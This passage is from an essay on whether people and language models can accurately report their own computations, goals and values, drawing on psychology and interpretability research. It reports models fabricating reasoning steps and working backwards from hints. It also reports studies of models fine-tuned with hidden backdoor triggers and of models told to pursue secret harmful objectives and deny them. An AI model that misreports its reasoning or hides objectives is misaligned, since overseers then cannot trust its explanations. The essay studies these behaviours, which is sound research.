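Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, tested how well people know the layout of a keyboard they use every day. The 100 typists averaged 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013). Given 80 seconds to write the letters on a drawing of a blank keyboard, they placed only about 15 of the 26 correctly. When the researchers asked about one key at a time, the typists were right 79% of the time. Some of the errors on the drawing therefore came from the difficulty of recalling a whole layout on paper, but even with single keys the typists were less accurate than when they typed.

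In Ericsson and Simon's theory, a learner attends to each step at first and stops noticing it with practice. Snyder and colleagues tested this by teaching 24 skilled typists the Dvorak keyboard, which has a different layout. Once they could type on it reasonably well, the typists placed 17 letters correctly, about as many as typists had placed on the familiar keyboard. Gordon Logan, who supervised the study, concluded that people can't know what their fingers are doing because they never consciously learn it. The result doesn't establish that, because the typists took the test after becoming proficient and may have known more of the layout at the start and then forgotten it.

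Typists who can't recall where a key is can find out by typing. Liu, Crump and Logan (2010), in *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, asked skilled typists for the direction from one letter to another. Some imagined the keyboard, some could look at it, and some typed the two letters before answering. Those who only imagined it were slower and less accurate than the other two groups. A typist who finds a key by watching where her finger goes is learning about her own skill from her behaviour, as an observer would.

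Logan and Crump's *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010) tested whether typists know what they have just typed, rather than whether they know the keyboard layout. Typists copied words while a computer secretly altered what appeared on the screen, sometimes adding a mistake to a correctly typed word and sometimes correcting a mistake. They tended to take the blame for the inserted mistakes and the credit for the corrected words. But their typing slowed after their own mistakes, even the ones the computer had hidden, and didn't slow after the inserted ones. So the process controlling their fingers had detected the real mistakes, even though their reports matched what the screen showed.

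### Sums that take time

People are often much better at reporting how they did a sum. In *The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies*, Siegler (1987) asked young children how they had solved each addition problem right after they answered it. Different methods should take different amounts of time. To add 3 and 9, a child who counts up from 9 needs three steps, one who counts out both numbers from 1 needs twelve, and one who remembers the answer doesn't need to count.

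If children's reports are accurate, their times on problems where they say they counted up from the larger number should depend on the size of the smaller one. Siegler found that they did, closely, and that the smaller number predicted times poorly on problems where children reported another method. Earlier researchers had averaged all the problems together and concluded that children of this age nearly always counted up from the larger number, which the children's reports showed to be wrong.

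This is good evidence that the reports were accurate, but weaker evidence of privileged access, because an observer could learn much the same thing by watching a child count on her fingers. Reports of method are also open to suggestion. *Telling Stories* (Kirk and Ashcraft, 2001) found that how often adults reported remembering answers depended on which method the instructions had led them to expect.

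Adults' reports also become less reliable as the steps get faster. Most adults say they simply know that 3 and 2 make 5. But Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the Problem-Size Effect in Small Additions*, found that adults took steadily longer to answer such sums as the numbers got larger. They suggested that adults may be counting too quickly to notice. If so, an adult who says "I just knew it" is describing her experience accurately but is mistaken about how she got the answer. Other psychologists explain the longer times by proposing that larger sums take longer to remember, so the times alone can't show whether adults are counting or remembering.

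People can therefore report operations they carry out one step at a time, slowly enough to attend to each step, if asked soon afterwards. They can't say much about operations that adjust a movement continuously or finish in a fraction of a second. For these, they report the visible result and assume the process matched it.

That supports the human half of the contrast for practised physical skills, since people knew what they were trying to do but not how they did it. But the experimenters had set the goal, so they needed no insight to report it. The contrast is much weaker for deliberate calculation, because a child who knows she wants the answer to 3 + 9 can usually also say how she got it.

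### How Claude added 36 and 59

A language model can give the answer to a short sum in a single token, without writing down any steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in 2024, does this. The researchers identified *features*, patterns of activation inside the model that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6, and traced how some features activated others.

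When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two paths in parallel. One made a rough estimate, in which features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other handled only the last digits, and its features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated one for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

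The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same two paths.

They had also used a task that doesn't look like addition to check that the last-digit path helps produce Claude's answers. Claude was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960, and it predicted the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

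Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, and Claude was right that the last digit depends on the 6 and the 9. But it left out the estimate, and the researchers traced nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add by whatever method gave the right answers in training. We would expect this of a model that copies the human profile, because people have written about counting on their fingers and carrying the 1, but nobody has written about estimating 92 and looking for a 5.

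This evidence comes from only one calculation by one model that is now well behind the best. Anthropic's method captures a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and some of what it finds may be an artifact of the tools. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for either the steps actually taken or a method that justifies the answer. A teacher usually wants the method, and Claude gave one.

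A correct explanation wouldn't have proved much either. In another case, Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the answer, Austin, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, Claude answered Sacramento. If someone asked Claude how it had reached Austin, it could correctly mention Texas just because a person would work it out that way. To test whether a model has access to its own processes, researchers would need many problems, some that it solves as people do and some that it solves differently, and would have to check whether its explanations changed with its methods.

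The steps a model writes out don't always match how it reached its answer. When Claude wrote out its steps for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features representing an intermediate step it had described, finding the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to that answer.

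### Answers about language and the probabilities behind them

The arithmetic case depends on laborious analysis of a network's internals. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) used the probability a model gives to a piece of text, which is much easier to measure. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

The researchers first used pairs of sentences that differed in one detail and only one of which was grammatical, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct score compares the probabilities of the sentences themselves:

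direct score = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

If a model assigns the first sentence 20 times the probability of the second, the direct score is about 3. The researchers got the other score by asking the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and comparing the probabilities of its possible answers in the same way. If the model is twice as likely to pick the first sentence as the second, this score is about 0.7. If the model's answers draw on the probabilities it assigns to the sentences, the two scores should rise and fall together across many pairs.

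A correlation between a model's own two scores doesn't show privileged access, since all competent models have learned much the same English. So Song and colleagues also compared each model's answers with the probabilities of every other model, including some near-twins trained in the same way from a different random start. A model with privileged access should predict its own probabilities better than it predicts those of a near-twin.

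The models' answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once the researchers accounted for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. The correlations between answers and probabilities were also low, never above 0.25 even within one model. The models seem to have understood the task, because they were accurate on both measures. The researchers found the same thing when they asked which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were made of nonsense or random words, so the models couldn't agree simply by all being right.

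However, these questions may have been unsuitable for finding self-knowledge, because "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English. A model could answer it properly by using its knowledge of grammar and ignoring its own probabilities, just as a linguist can judge a sentence unacceptable while knowing that she often says such things. The results show that models don't use their own probabilities when answering questions about language, but they don't show how a model would answer if asked directly which sentence it was more likely to write. Even an accurate report of a probability wouldn't explain how the model arrived at it, because a probability is closer to a tendency than to an operation.

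Song and colleagues' comparison of very similar models is still a stricter test than most. Binder and colleagues found that trained models predicted themselves better than other models could, but Song and colleagues point out that this study didn't control for how similar the models were. If two models differ in what they find easy to predict, each may appear to have special knowledge of itself.

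### What a model would need to know to time itself

Speed is a more ordinary operational detail. Models estimate their own speed badly, as the comparison of four models on 68 tasks showed. The correlation between estimated and real times was 0.55 for GPT-5, 0.35 for GPT-4o, and 0.18 and −0.06 for the two small open models.

Garikaparthi also tested whether models could tell which of two tasks would take them longer. They nearly always could when the pairs were chosen at random, since writing a program takes longer than writing a summary. Garikaparthi then chose 26 pairs to defeat such rules of thumb. In 11 of them, the task that sounded harder took less time. For example, one model took 9.4 seconds to write code for a type of computer cache, a task labelled hard, and 10.1 seconds to solve a logic puzzle labelled medium. GPT-5 got only 2 of these 11 pairs right. Eleven pairs is a small sample,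 and they were selected so that anyone who relied on difficulty would fail, but a model with any sense of its own speed should have done better.

A model's input usually contains no record of how fast the model is running or how long it has been writing. Garikaparthi estimates that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a powerful processor, 8 over a network and 20 on a home computer. The model would perform the same computation in each case, so even perfect access to its own activations wouldn't reveal the difference in speed.

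A model could in principle estimate how long it had been writing by counting its tokens and dividing by its speed, if it were given that speed. The estimate would be useful to anyone scheduling the model's work, but it would be a calculation from supplied facts, not introspection. A person without a watch can feel that roughly an hour has passed because she experienced the whole hour and has years of practice comparing such feelings with clocks.

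### Training a model to explain its computation

If models don't describe their hidden computation because they were never trained to, researchers could train them to do it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this with models of about 8 billion parameters in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models separately on three kinds of question, and determined the correct answers by experiment rather than from human explanations.

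One kind of question was about what a feature, or pattern of activation, responds to. If the feature was strongest on the words Tokyo, Paris and NYC, the right answer was "city names". The researchers took the right answers from an existing catalogue of descriptions, which other software had generated from the texts that activated each feature.

Another asked a model to predict how changing some of its activations would affect its answer. Researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether its answer changed from France to Italy.

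The remaining kind of question was about hints. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and ran the model with and without it. They trained the model to say whether removing the hint would change its answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

| Question | Model described | Trained on itself | A different model, trained on it | Itself, without this training |
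|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does this feature respond to? | Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| What happens if this activation changes? | Qwen3-8B | 64 | 54 | 5 |
| What happens if the hint is removed? | Qwen3-8B | 83 | 58 | 9 |

In the first row, another language model scored how closely the descriptions matched the catalogue, from 0 to 100. The other rows show the percentage of answers that were completely right. The different model was Qwen3-8B in the first row and Llama-3.1-8B in the others.

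Untrained models predicted the effects of changes very poorly. Without training, Qwen reported in only 8.6% of cases that a hint had affected its answer, though the researchers had arranged for the hint to do so in about half of them. Training improved the results greatly, and a model generally learned to describe itself better than a different model learned to describe it. It also needed less data to learn this. Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores on features after seeing 0.8% of the training data.

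Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access. But Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the model in the first row, scored 77 when trained to describe its successor's features, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions also scored 77. On a harder test, which used whole activations instead of single features and a different scoring scale, the first-row model scored 50, Llama-3-8B scored 49 and Qwen scored 21. A much larger Llama model did worse than the small ones on both tests, though it improved when the researchers first trained it to translate the small model's activations into its own.

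So any model with similar activations had the advantage, not only the model itself. That agrees with Song and colleagues' finding about language, and by their standard the advantage isn't privileged access. For the other two kinds of question, the main comparison was between Qwen and Llama, which are not closely related, so a more similar model might have done as well as the model itself there too.

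The way the researchers asked about features also made the task unlike introspection. They copied the activation pattern and fed it into the trained model as though it were a word, so the model had to interpret a pattern it was given and didn't need to notice one of its own. And the trained model was describing the original model, which the researchers had left unchanged. The question about hints is closest to an ordinary request for self-report, because the model saw only text. It could have answered by working out what it would say with and without the hint. That would give it a real advantage over a stranger, though it would learn only what had affected its answer, not how.

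The trained models did more than memorise. They described features that weren't in their training data, and did so much better than a program that copied the description of the most similar training feature. They could also describe whole activations after training only on single features. The catalogue was imperfect, and by one measure the trained model's descriptions predicted when features would be active slightly better than the catalogue's did.

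Nobody has shown that a model trained on one kind of question can answer another kind. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li lists this among the approach's open problems and warns that many questions have obvious answers. In "Paris is the capital of", anyone can guess that "Paris" matters more than "the", so a model could score well without examining itself. Training a model to describe itself may also change what it describes, though in Guo and colleagues' experiments the explanations mostly changed to match. Those experiments, too, tested whether models could report what affected an answer, not which steps produced it.

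### Do models report operational details well?

If "operational details" means facts about how a model is running, the claim is mostly false for facts that vary between runs, such as the model's speed. People are no better at reporting the speed of their own nerve impulses.

If the question is about the visible record of the model's work, the model only has to read back what it wrote. It may still not summarise that record honestly, and the cosine example shows that the record itself may describe steps that never happened.

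The evidence counts against the claim that language models can report their hidden computation. Claude described a method that it apparently hadn't used, and models that hadn't been trained for the task could hardly identify what would change their answers. Training helped with narrow questions, but it is doubtful that the improvement came from privileged access. No one has yet trained a model to give a general account of how it does something and checked that account against its computation.

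The reverse profile also requires models to report their operations better than their standards, but the evidence so far suggests the opposite. GPT-4o reported preferences that researchers had instilled in it with moderate accuracy, without being trained to report them. The studies of hidden operations used different models and measures, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they don't support the idea that models know how they work better than they know what they prefer.

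## Comparing stated goals and values with behaviour

In most of the human experiments so far, the experimenter set the goal. To test whether people know their own goals, researchers need to study goals that no one assigned to the participants.

They also need to distinguish between the several things that people call goals. The woman looking for a flat knows what she intends partly because she decided on it, but she could still be wrong about her lasting motives and her standards.

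### Motives in stories and on questionnaires

Psychologists who study motivation have long suspected that people don't know what drives them, so they look for evidence of motives beyond self-description. In the Picture Story Exercise, people write a short story about each of several pictures, such as one of a ship's captain or one of trapeze artists. Trained scorers then count certain themes in the stories. A character who discovers a cure for cancer adds to the writer's score for achievement, and one who is glad to see an old friend adds to the score for affiliation.

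Psychologists use these scores to measure *implicit motives*, which are dispositions to enjoy and seek certain kinds of experience. People may be unaware of these dispositions. *Explicit motives* are the motives people attribute to themselves, for example by agreeing with "I feel confident when directing the activities of others" on a questionnaire.

Implicit and explicit measures of people's lasting motives hardly agree, though they should if people knew those motives. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined studies of 6,151 people and found an overall correlation of 0.13 after correcting for measurement error, which means that one score accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement and 0.12 for affiliation. The correlation for power was 0.04, which is indistinguishable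 from zero. Individual studies ranged from −0.21 to 0.61, and later studies tended to find less agreement than earlier ones.

Motive scores from stories and from self-reports correlate only weakly, even when the two tasks are made more alike. In *Are Implicit and Explicit Motive Measures Statistically Independent?*, Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues (2009) had 190 students write stories about eight pictures and later answer questions about the same pictures. The questions matched the themes that scorers looked for in the stories. For example, the scorers counted characters who tried to impress others, so students had to say whether they would try to impress people if they were in the picture. The correlations were 0.18 for power, 0.11 for achievement and 0.12 for affiliation.

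Schultheiss and his colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different systems, one driven by feelings and the other by a person's idea of herself. They cite a 1955 experiment in which achievement scores from stories predicted how well people solved anagrams, while questionnaire scores predicted how closely people's judgments about art followed an expert's. According to *The added value of implicit motives for management research*, implicit motives predict effort and spontaneous behaviour, and explicit motives predict deliberate choices.

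This defends self-reports only in part. A man who says he values achievement may be right about what he would choose on reflection, and so about his values. But if his stories reveal something that determines how hard he works, he has a motive he can't report. It is less certain that the stories reveal this. Nobody has an independent measure of how much someone enjoys power, and *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* warns that unreliable measurement can make two related things look unrelated. Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for this but had difficulty estimating how reliable the measures were.

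The low correlation also doesn't show that people misreport their goals. The correlation with story scores was no higher, at 0.09, in the studies that asked about specific personal goals instead of general motives. But a woman can accurately say she is working towards a promotion even if she takes little pleasure in managing people and is wrong about how much she will enjoy being promoted.

### Goals that people may not know they have

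Some psychologists have made the stronger claim that people can pursue a goal without knowing they have it. *The Unconscious Will* (Custers and Aarts, 2010) reviews experiments in which researchers tried to set a goal in people's minds by exposing them to related words or objects, a technique called *priming*. In a 2001 study by John Bargh and colleagues, students who solved a word puzzle containing words like "win" and "achieve" did better on later puzzles than students who had seen neutral words. When questioned, the students who had seen the achievement words didn't think the first puzzle had affected them. In other experiments, people became more competitive after seeing a briefcase on a desk.

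Custers and Aarts acknowledge that the students might have consciously decided to try harder, because they had read the words. Other researchers therefore used primes that people couldn't consciously see. In one experiment, people squeezed a handgrip to earn money, and before each squeeze a picture of a pound or a penny showed how much they could earn. They squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture was too faint or brief to notice.

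This is weaker evidence for unconscious goals than it seems, because people knew they were squeezing to earn money. The hidden picture affected how hard they worked towards a goal they could have reported. Custers and Aarts also describe a more relevant finding. When researchers questioned people after hidden primes, those who had worked harder generally said they had been more motivated, but the primes didn't change how motivated people said they were. Custers and Aarts suggest that people may infer their motivation from what they have just done, which is how Carruthers thinks people learn about all their attitudes.

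The puzzle experiment is weaker evidence because other researchers have failed to reproduce it. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) tried twice, using sealed puzzles so that the experimenter didn't know which words each student had seen. In the first attempt, with 98 students, those who had seen achievement words found an average of 17.8 hidden words, compared with 19.4 for the others. This difference was the opposite of the one expected and could easily have arisen by chance. The second attempt, with 66 students, added a five-minute delay, which had strengthened the original effect, but again found no benefit. Bargh no longer had the original puzzles, so the researchers made new ones. Their samples were too small to rule out a slight benefit, but the results count against a large one. Large projects involving many laboratories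 have also failed to reproduce other famous priming effects.

*Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023), a meta-analysis, found that priming had a moderate average effect on behaviour. In *Priming* (2026), Replication Index objects that if researchers mostly published their successes, averaging them reproduces the bias. It adds that a significant average doesn't show that the effects occur outside awareness. This second objection matters more for self-knowledge, because even if a word reliably makes people try harder, they have an unconscious goal only if they couldn't report it while it was guiding them, and experimenters mostly asked about motivation afterwards.

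There is therefore little good evidence that people pursue goals they couldn't report at the time. These experiments don't refute the claim that people can report their present intentions, but they don't confirm it either, since researchers can seldom establish what someone intends except by asking. The evidence from stories gives some reason to doubt that people can report their lasting motives.

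### Moral principles that people apply but can't state

Moral judgments are a better test of what people know about their standards, because researchers can change one detail of a case and see whether people judge it differently. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) had 332 people rate the behaviour in 30 such cases on a scale from forbidden to obligatory.

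In several of the cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of it, and the man's body slows the boxcar enough to save the five. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track but also drops a man onto that track, where the boxcar hits him. Evan needs the man to be hit for his plan to work, whereas Dennis only foresees that he will be. Frank pushes the man with his own hands. Jeff chooses not to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling.

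People judged harm more severely when it came from action rather than inaction, when it was the means to a goal rather than a side effect, and when it involved physical contact. The average ratings followed these principles in all 18 pairs of cases, though the difference in one pair could have been due to chance.

The researchers then showed people pairs that they had rated in line with a principle and asked them to justify the difference.

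| Principle | Gave a reason that could explain their ratings | Were unsure how to justify them | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is worse than omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm by contact is worse | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

For the means principle, people also often said they had clicked the wrong button, or relied on facts that weren't in the story. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues examined the same principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, in another large web study, *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007).

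People evidently apply some standards they can't readily state. But even the 81% isn't clear evidence of privileged access, because people had the two stories side by side when they explained their judgements. Anyone could see that Evan pulled a lever and Jeff did nothing, and Cushman and colleagues accept that people may have worked out the principle only when asked. The difference between a means and a side effect is also harder to put into words than the difference between acting and doing nothing. To measure access, the researchers would have needed observers to read the same pairs and guess why someone else had judged the two stories differently.

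The answers about physical contact also show that people can identify a standard they reject. They could usually say that contact had made the difference, but many were unwilling to defend it as morally important. A questionnaire about their values would probably have missed this standard.

Cushman and Young (2011) later found evidence that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, influence moral judgment by changing how people see the non-moral facts. If people see Evan as having killed more deliberately than Dennis, for example, they could accurately report a simple standard, that deliberate killing is worse, but be unable to say what made Evan's act look more deliberate. On this interpretation, part of what people couldn't report was an operation, so the results would fit the human half of the contrast better than they first appear to.

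### What people say they want from a chatbot

In Morris and colleagues' study, people choosing between homes reported their attribute weights quite accurately, but a table showed them how each home scored on each attribute. People usually have to judge for themselves how informative or helpful something is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that having to make these judgements makes a large difference to whether people seem to know what they want.

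One study used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual, safe or creative. Each person then had several conversations. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer from 1 to 100. If people know their standards, being factual should raise an answer's rating most among those who say they care most about facts.

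Chen and colleagues first measured the qualities from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content, and warning phrases as a sign of safety. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority rewarded answers that scored higher on its text measure no more than others did (a difference of 0.00 points). When the researchers instead measured the same qualities by how other participants had perceived each model's answers, the difference rose to 0.85 points. The effect disappeared when they matched each priority with the wrong quality, so people weren't just rewarding models that everyone liked.

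The text measures were poor substitutes for what people meant. The count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer. A researcher who relied on it would have mistaken a fault in the measure for poor self-knowledge.

The extra 0.85 points for perceived qualities is small on a 100-point scale, and knowing people's priorities didn't help to predict which answers they would prefer. Models that people saw as strong in one quality were mostly strong in the others too, which makes it hard to tell the qualities apart.

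Length had the strongest association with ratings, though the survey hadn't asked about it. An answer that was one standard deviation longer was rated about 5.6 points higher. How people ranked the seven qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded length. But those who had asked for shorter answers after earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, so some people did know how they felt about this concrete feature.

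When people explained a particular choice, their reasons closely followed their ratings of the chosen answer's qualities and had little relation to its measured features. They may have been accurately reporting what they had perceived. But they gave the reasons and ratings together, after the conversation, so they may have made the two match.

People also judged longer answers to be more factual. A person might therefore correctly say that she wants facts without realising that she judges factual content partly by length. This resembles the suggestion about moral judgment, that people can report a standard without knowing how they decide whether something meets it. The evidence here is only suggestive, because longer answers often do contain more facts.

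### Models that describe a tendency nobody named

Researchers can give a model a new tendency and then ask the model about it, which they can't easily do with a person. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to always take the riskier option in choices about money. The training examples never described this tendency. When the researchers asked about its attitude to risk, the model called itself bold, while a version trained on the safer options called itself cautious. Another model, trained to write insecure code without warning the user, said that its code was insecure.

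These results, like Plunkett and colleagues' results with random attribute weights, are hard to explain as recitation. Another possible explanation is that training on risky choices makes a model use bold language about everything, including itself. Betley and colleagues partly addressed this by training models to behave differently as different characters, and found that the models could describe the characters separately.

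The models were less able to report the conditions under which a tendency applied. The researchers trained some of them to behave unusually only when a certain trigger appeared in the text. These models could sometimes report that their behaviour depended on something hidden, but they usually couldn't identify the trigger.

### Questionnaires for finished models

Models do much worse when researchers ask about tendencies the models acquired in ordinary development. Earlier researchers mostly used human personality tests, which models might have failed only because human traits don't describe them well. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead wrote 300 questionnaire items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers.

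Contreras gave the items to 25 models, 30 times each, and found that their answers varied along five dimensions. He then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests. Three leading models judged all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Dimension | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
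|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (keeps to the request, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

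Human and model judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match either group's judgments. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, but self-reports of it still didn't predict how many words a model wrote.

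On responsiveness, self-reports matched the judgments of other models much better than those of people. A developer who checked self-reports only against model judges could therefore conclude that the reports were accurate. Contreras found that length and formatting didn't explain the agreement between self-reports and model judges. They may agree because the models and the judges share an idea of what a good assistant is like. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was based on only 25 models and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

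Self-knowledge alone is also not enough to score well on the questionnaire. A model has to give itself a higher rating for guardedness than less guarded models give themselves, and it can't know how they will answer. Two models might each have a fair idea of how often they refuse requests but disagree about what counts as "often". People have the same difficulty with questionnaires, though they can at least compare themselves with other people.

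A more serious problem is that the self-reports depended on how Contreras asked. When he described situations and had the models pick what they would do, their answers ranked the models in a completely different order than their answers to direct questions about the same tendencies. If both kinds of answer came from knowledge of the same tendency, the two rankings should have agreed at least roughly.

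Studies of values have found similar gaps. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values models said they held with the actions they chose in everyday situations. The two matched much better in some models and situations than in others. But the models only picked actions from written options, so the study was closer to comparing answers to two questionnaires than to comparing stated values with behaviour.

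### Model judges that see alike and choose differently

To test whether a model knows its standards, researchers first have to find out what those standards are, and it helps if they differ from other models' standards. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identified the standards of 21 models acting as judges. The judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers and chose which answer was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

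When two judges preferred different answers, they still gave the same verdict on an attribute 85.9% of the time. For instance, 19 judges split eight to eleven over two workout plans, but all of them found the same plan more specific. Agreement was lower on some of the attributes that mattered most to the judges' choices, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

Cao and colleagues then fitted weights to each judge's choices, much as Morris and colleagues did for people. Two halves of a judge's data gave nearly the same weights, but the weights differed between judges. One of Google's Gemma models weighted following instructions above correctness, and an older one weighted empathy above correctness.

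Nobody asked the judges to state these weights, so the study can't show whether they know them, but its results could be used to test this. Different judges' weights correlated at about 0.61 on average, so a judge that perfectly described a typical other judge's weights would still score about 0.61 against its own. A judge would have to score higher than that to show that it knew what was distinctive about itself. This would be a harder test than asking it to mention a misleading label, because a generic account of good judging wouldn't be enough.

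The study also shows why a model's agreement with a stated standard is weak evidence of how the model applies it. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a list of six criteria to apply. All four became more accurate, but the weights one judge gave the criteria moved further from those the researchers wanted. The list didn't specify how much each criterion should count, so a judge could sincerely endorse all six and still weight them differently than the researchers intended.

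### Training a model to admit its objective

A model may also know its goal and hide it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual mistakes when asked about them, then tested whether this made them more honest about their goals. The researchers gave a model an ordinary task and told it also to pursue a harmful objective in secret. When questioned, the original model never admitted to the objective. After the training, questioning revealed nearly every hidden objective, even when the model was under pressure to keep it secret, though the model didn't always give all the details.

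It is encouraging that practice in admitting small mistakes carried over to something so different. But the secret objective was in the model's instructions, so the training made the model more willing to disclose something it could already read. It's unclear whether this would help with an objective that the model had acquired in training and that wasn't in its context window, because the model might be unable to detect it. If the model denied having such an objective, an interrogator couldn't tell whether it was lying or didn't know.

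### Reciting values or reading them off

During *post-training*, when developers turn a pre-trained network into an assistant, they may train it to be honest and, separately, to say that it values honesty. If both succeed, the model's statement is true, but the model could be repeating what it was trained to say without drawing on whatever makes it honest. The stockbrokers who had learned how much each indicator ought to count were in a similar position.

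Models can describe a tendency that researchers have just instilled but give poor accounts of how they differ from other finished models. Training in how to talk about themselves could explain this. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, nobody had taught the model what to say about its attitude to risk, but a commercial model has probably been trained extensively to talk about its caution and helpfulness. Contreras suggests that this training produces a consistent picture of a helpful assistant without making the picture match the model's behaviour.

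To tell recitation from self-knowledge, researchers would have to create cases in which the two would lead to different answers. Suppose a developer has trained a model to put honesty before politeness and to say so. Researchers could train one copy on hundreds of choices in which politeness wins, without mentioning the change. They could train a second copy on statements that it puts politeness first, and check that its choices still favour honesty. Then they would ask each copy whether honesty or politeness matters more to it.

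If the model bases its answers on whatever guides its choices, the copy with the new choices should answer "politeness" and the copy with the new statements should still answer "honesty". If it repeats statements it has learned, the answers should be reversed. A mixed result is quite likely, because a model could draw on both sources. In that case, the researchers could estimate how much each one contributes.

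Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment comes closest to this, because an assistant would normally say that its code was safe, and the fine-tuned model said its code was unsafe. But training on insecure code can also make a model behave badly in general, so the admission may have been part of a broader change in behaviour. Even a report that matches the model's new choices could come from cached self-knowledge that is separate from the preference itself. To rule that out, researchers would need to change the preference inside the network and see whether the report changes with it.

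## Changing a brain or a network from inside and asking what it notices

The most direct way to test whether a report draws on the state it describes is to change that state from inside, keep everything the subject sees or reads the same, and see whether the report changes too. Surgeons can occasionally do this with people, and researchers can do it with a language model as often as they like.

### Stimulating the brains of awake patients

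Surgeons who remove brain tumours sometimes keep the patient awake and first stimulate the brain with a weak current to check which areas to protect. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) studied seven patients during such operations.

Electrical stimulation of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move their lips and talk, depending on the side stimulated. Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, quotes a patient who felt a desire to lick his lips. After a stronger current he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" He had done neither, and recordings from the patients' muscles showed no activity.

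Stimulating the premotor cortex, nearer the front, had the opposite effect. The current made patients move their mouths and limbs, but they firmly denied having moved. One man bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and turned his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything.

Patients reported an intention without a movement and missed a movement without an intention, as the human half of the contrast seems to predict. But the missed movements may not test that prediction, because a surgeon's current produced them and they weren't steps the patients took towards goals of their own. Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, suggest that the patients may have missed the movements because they hadn't intended any, so their brains had no expected movement to compare with the real one.

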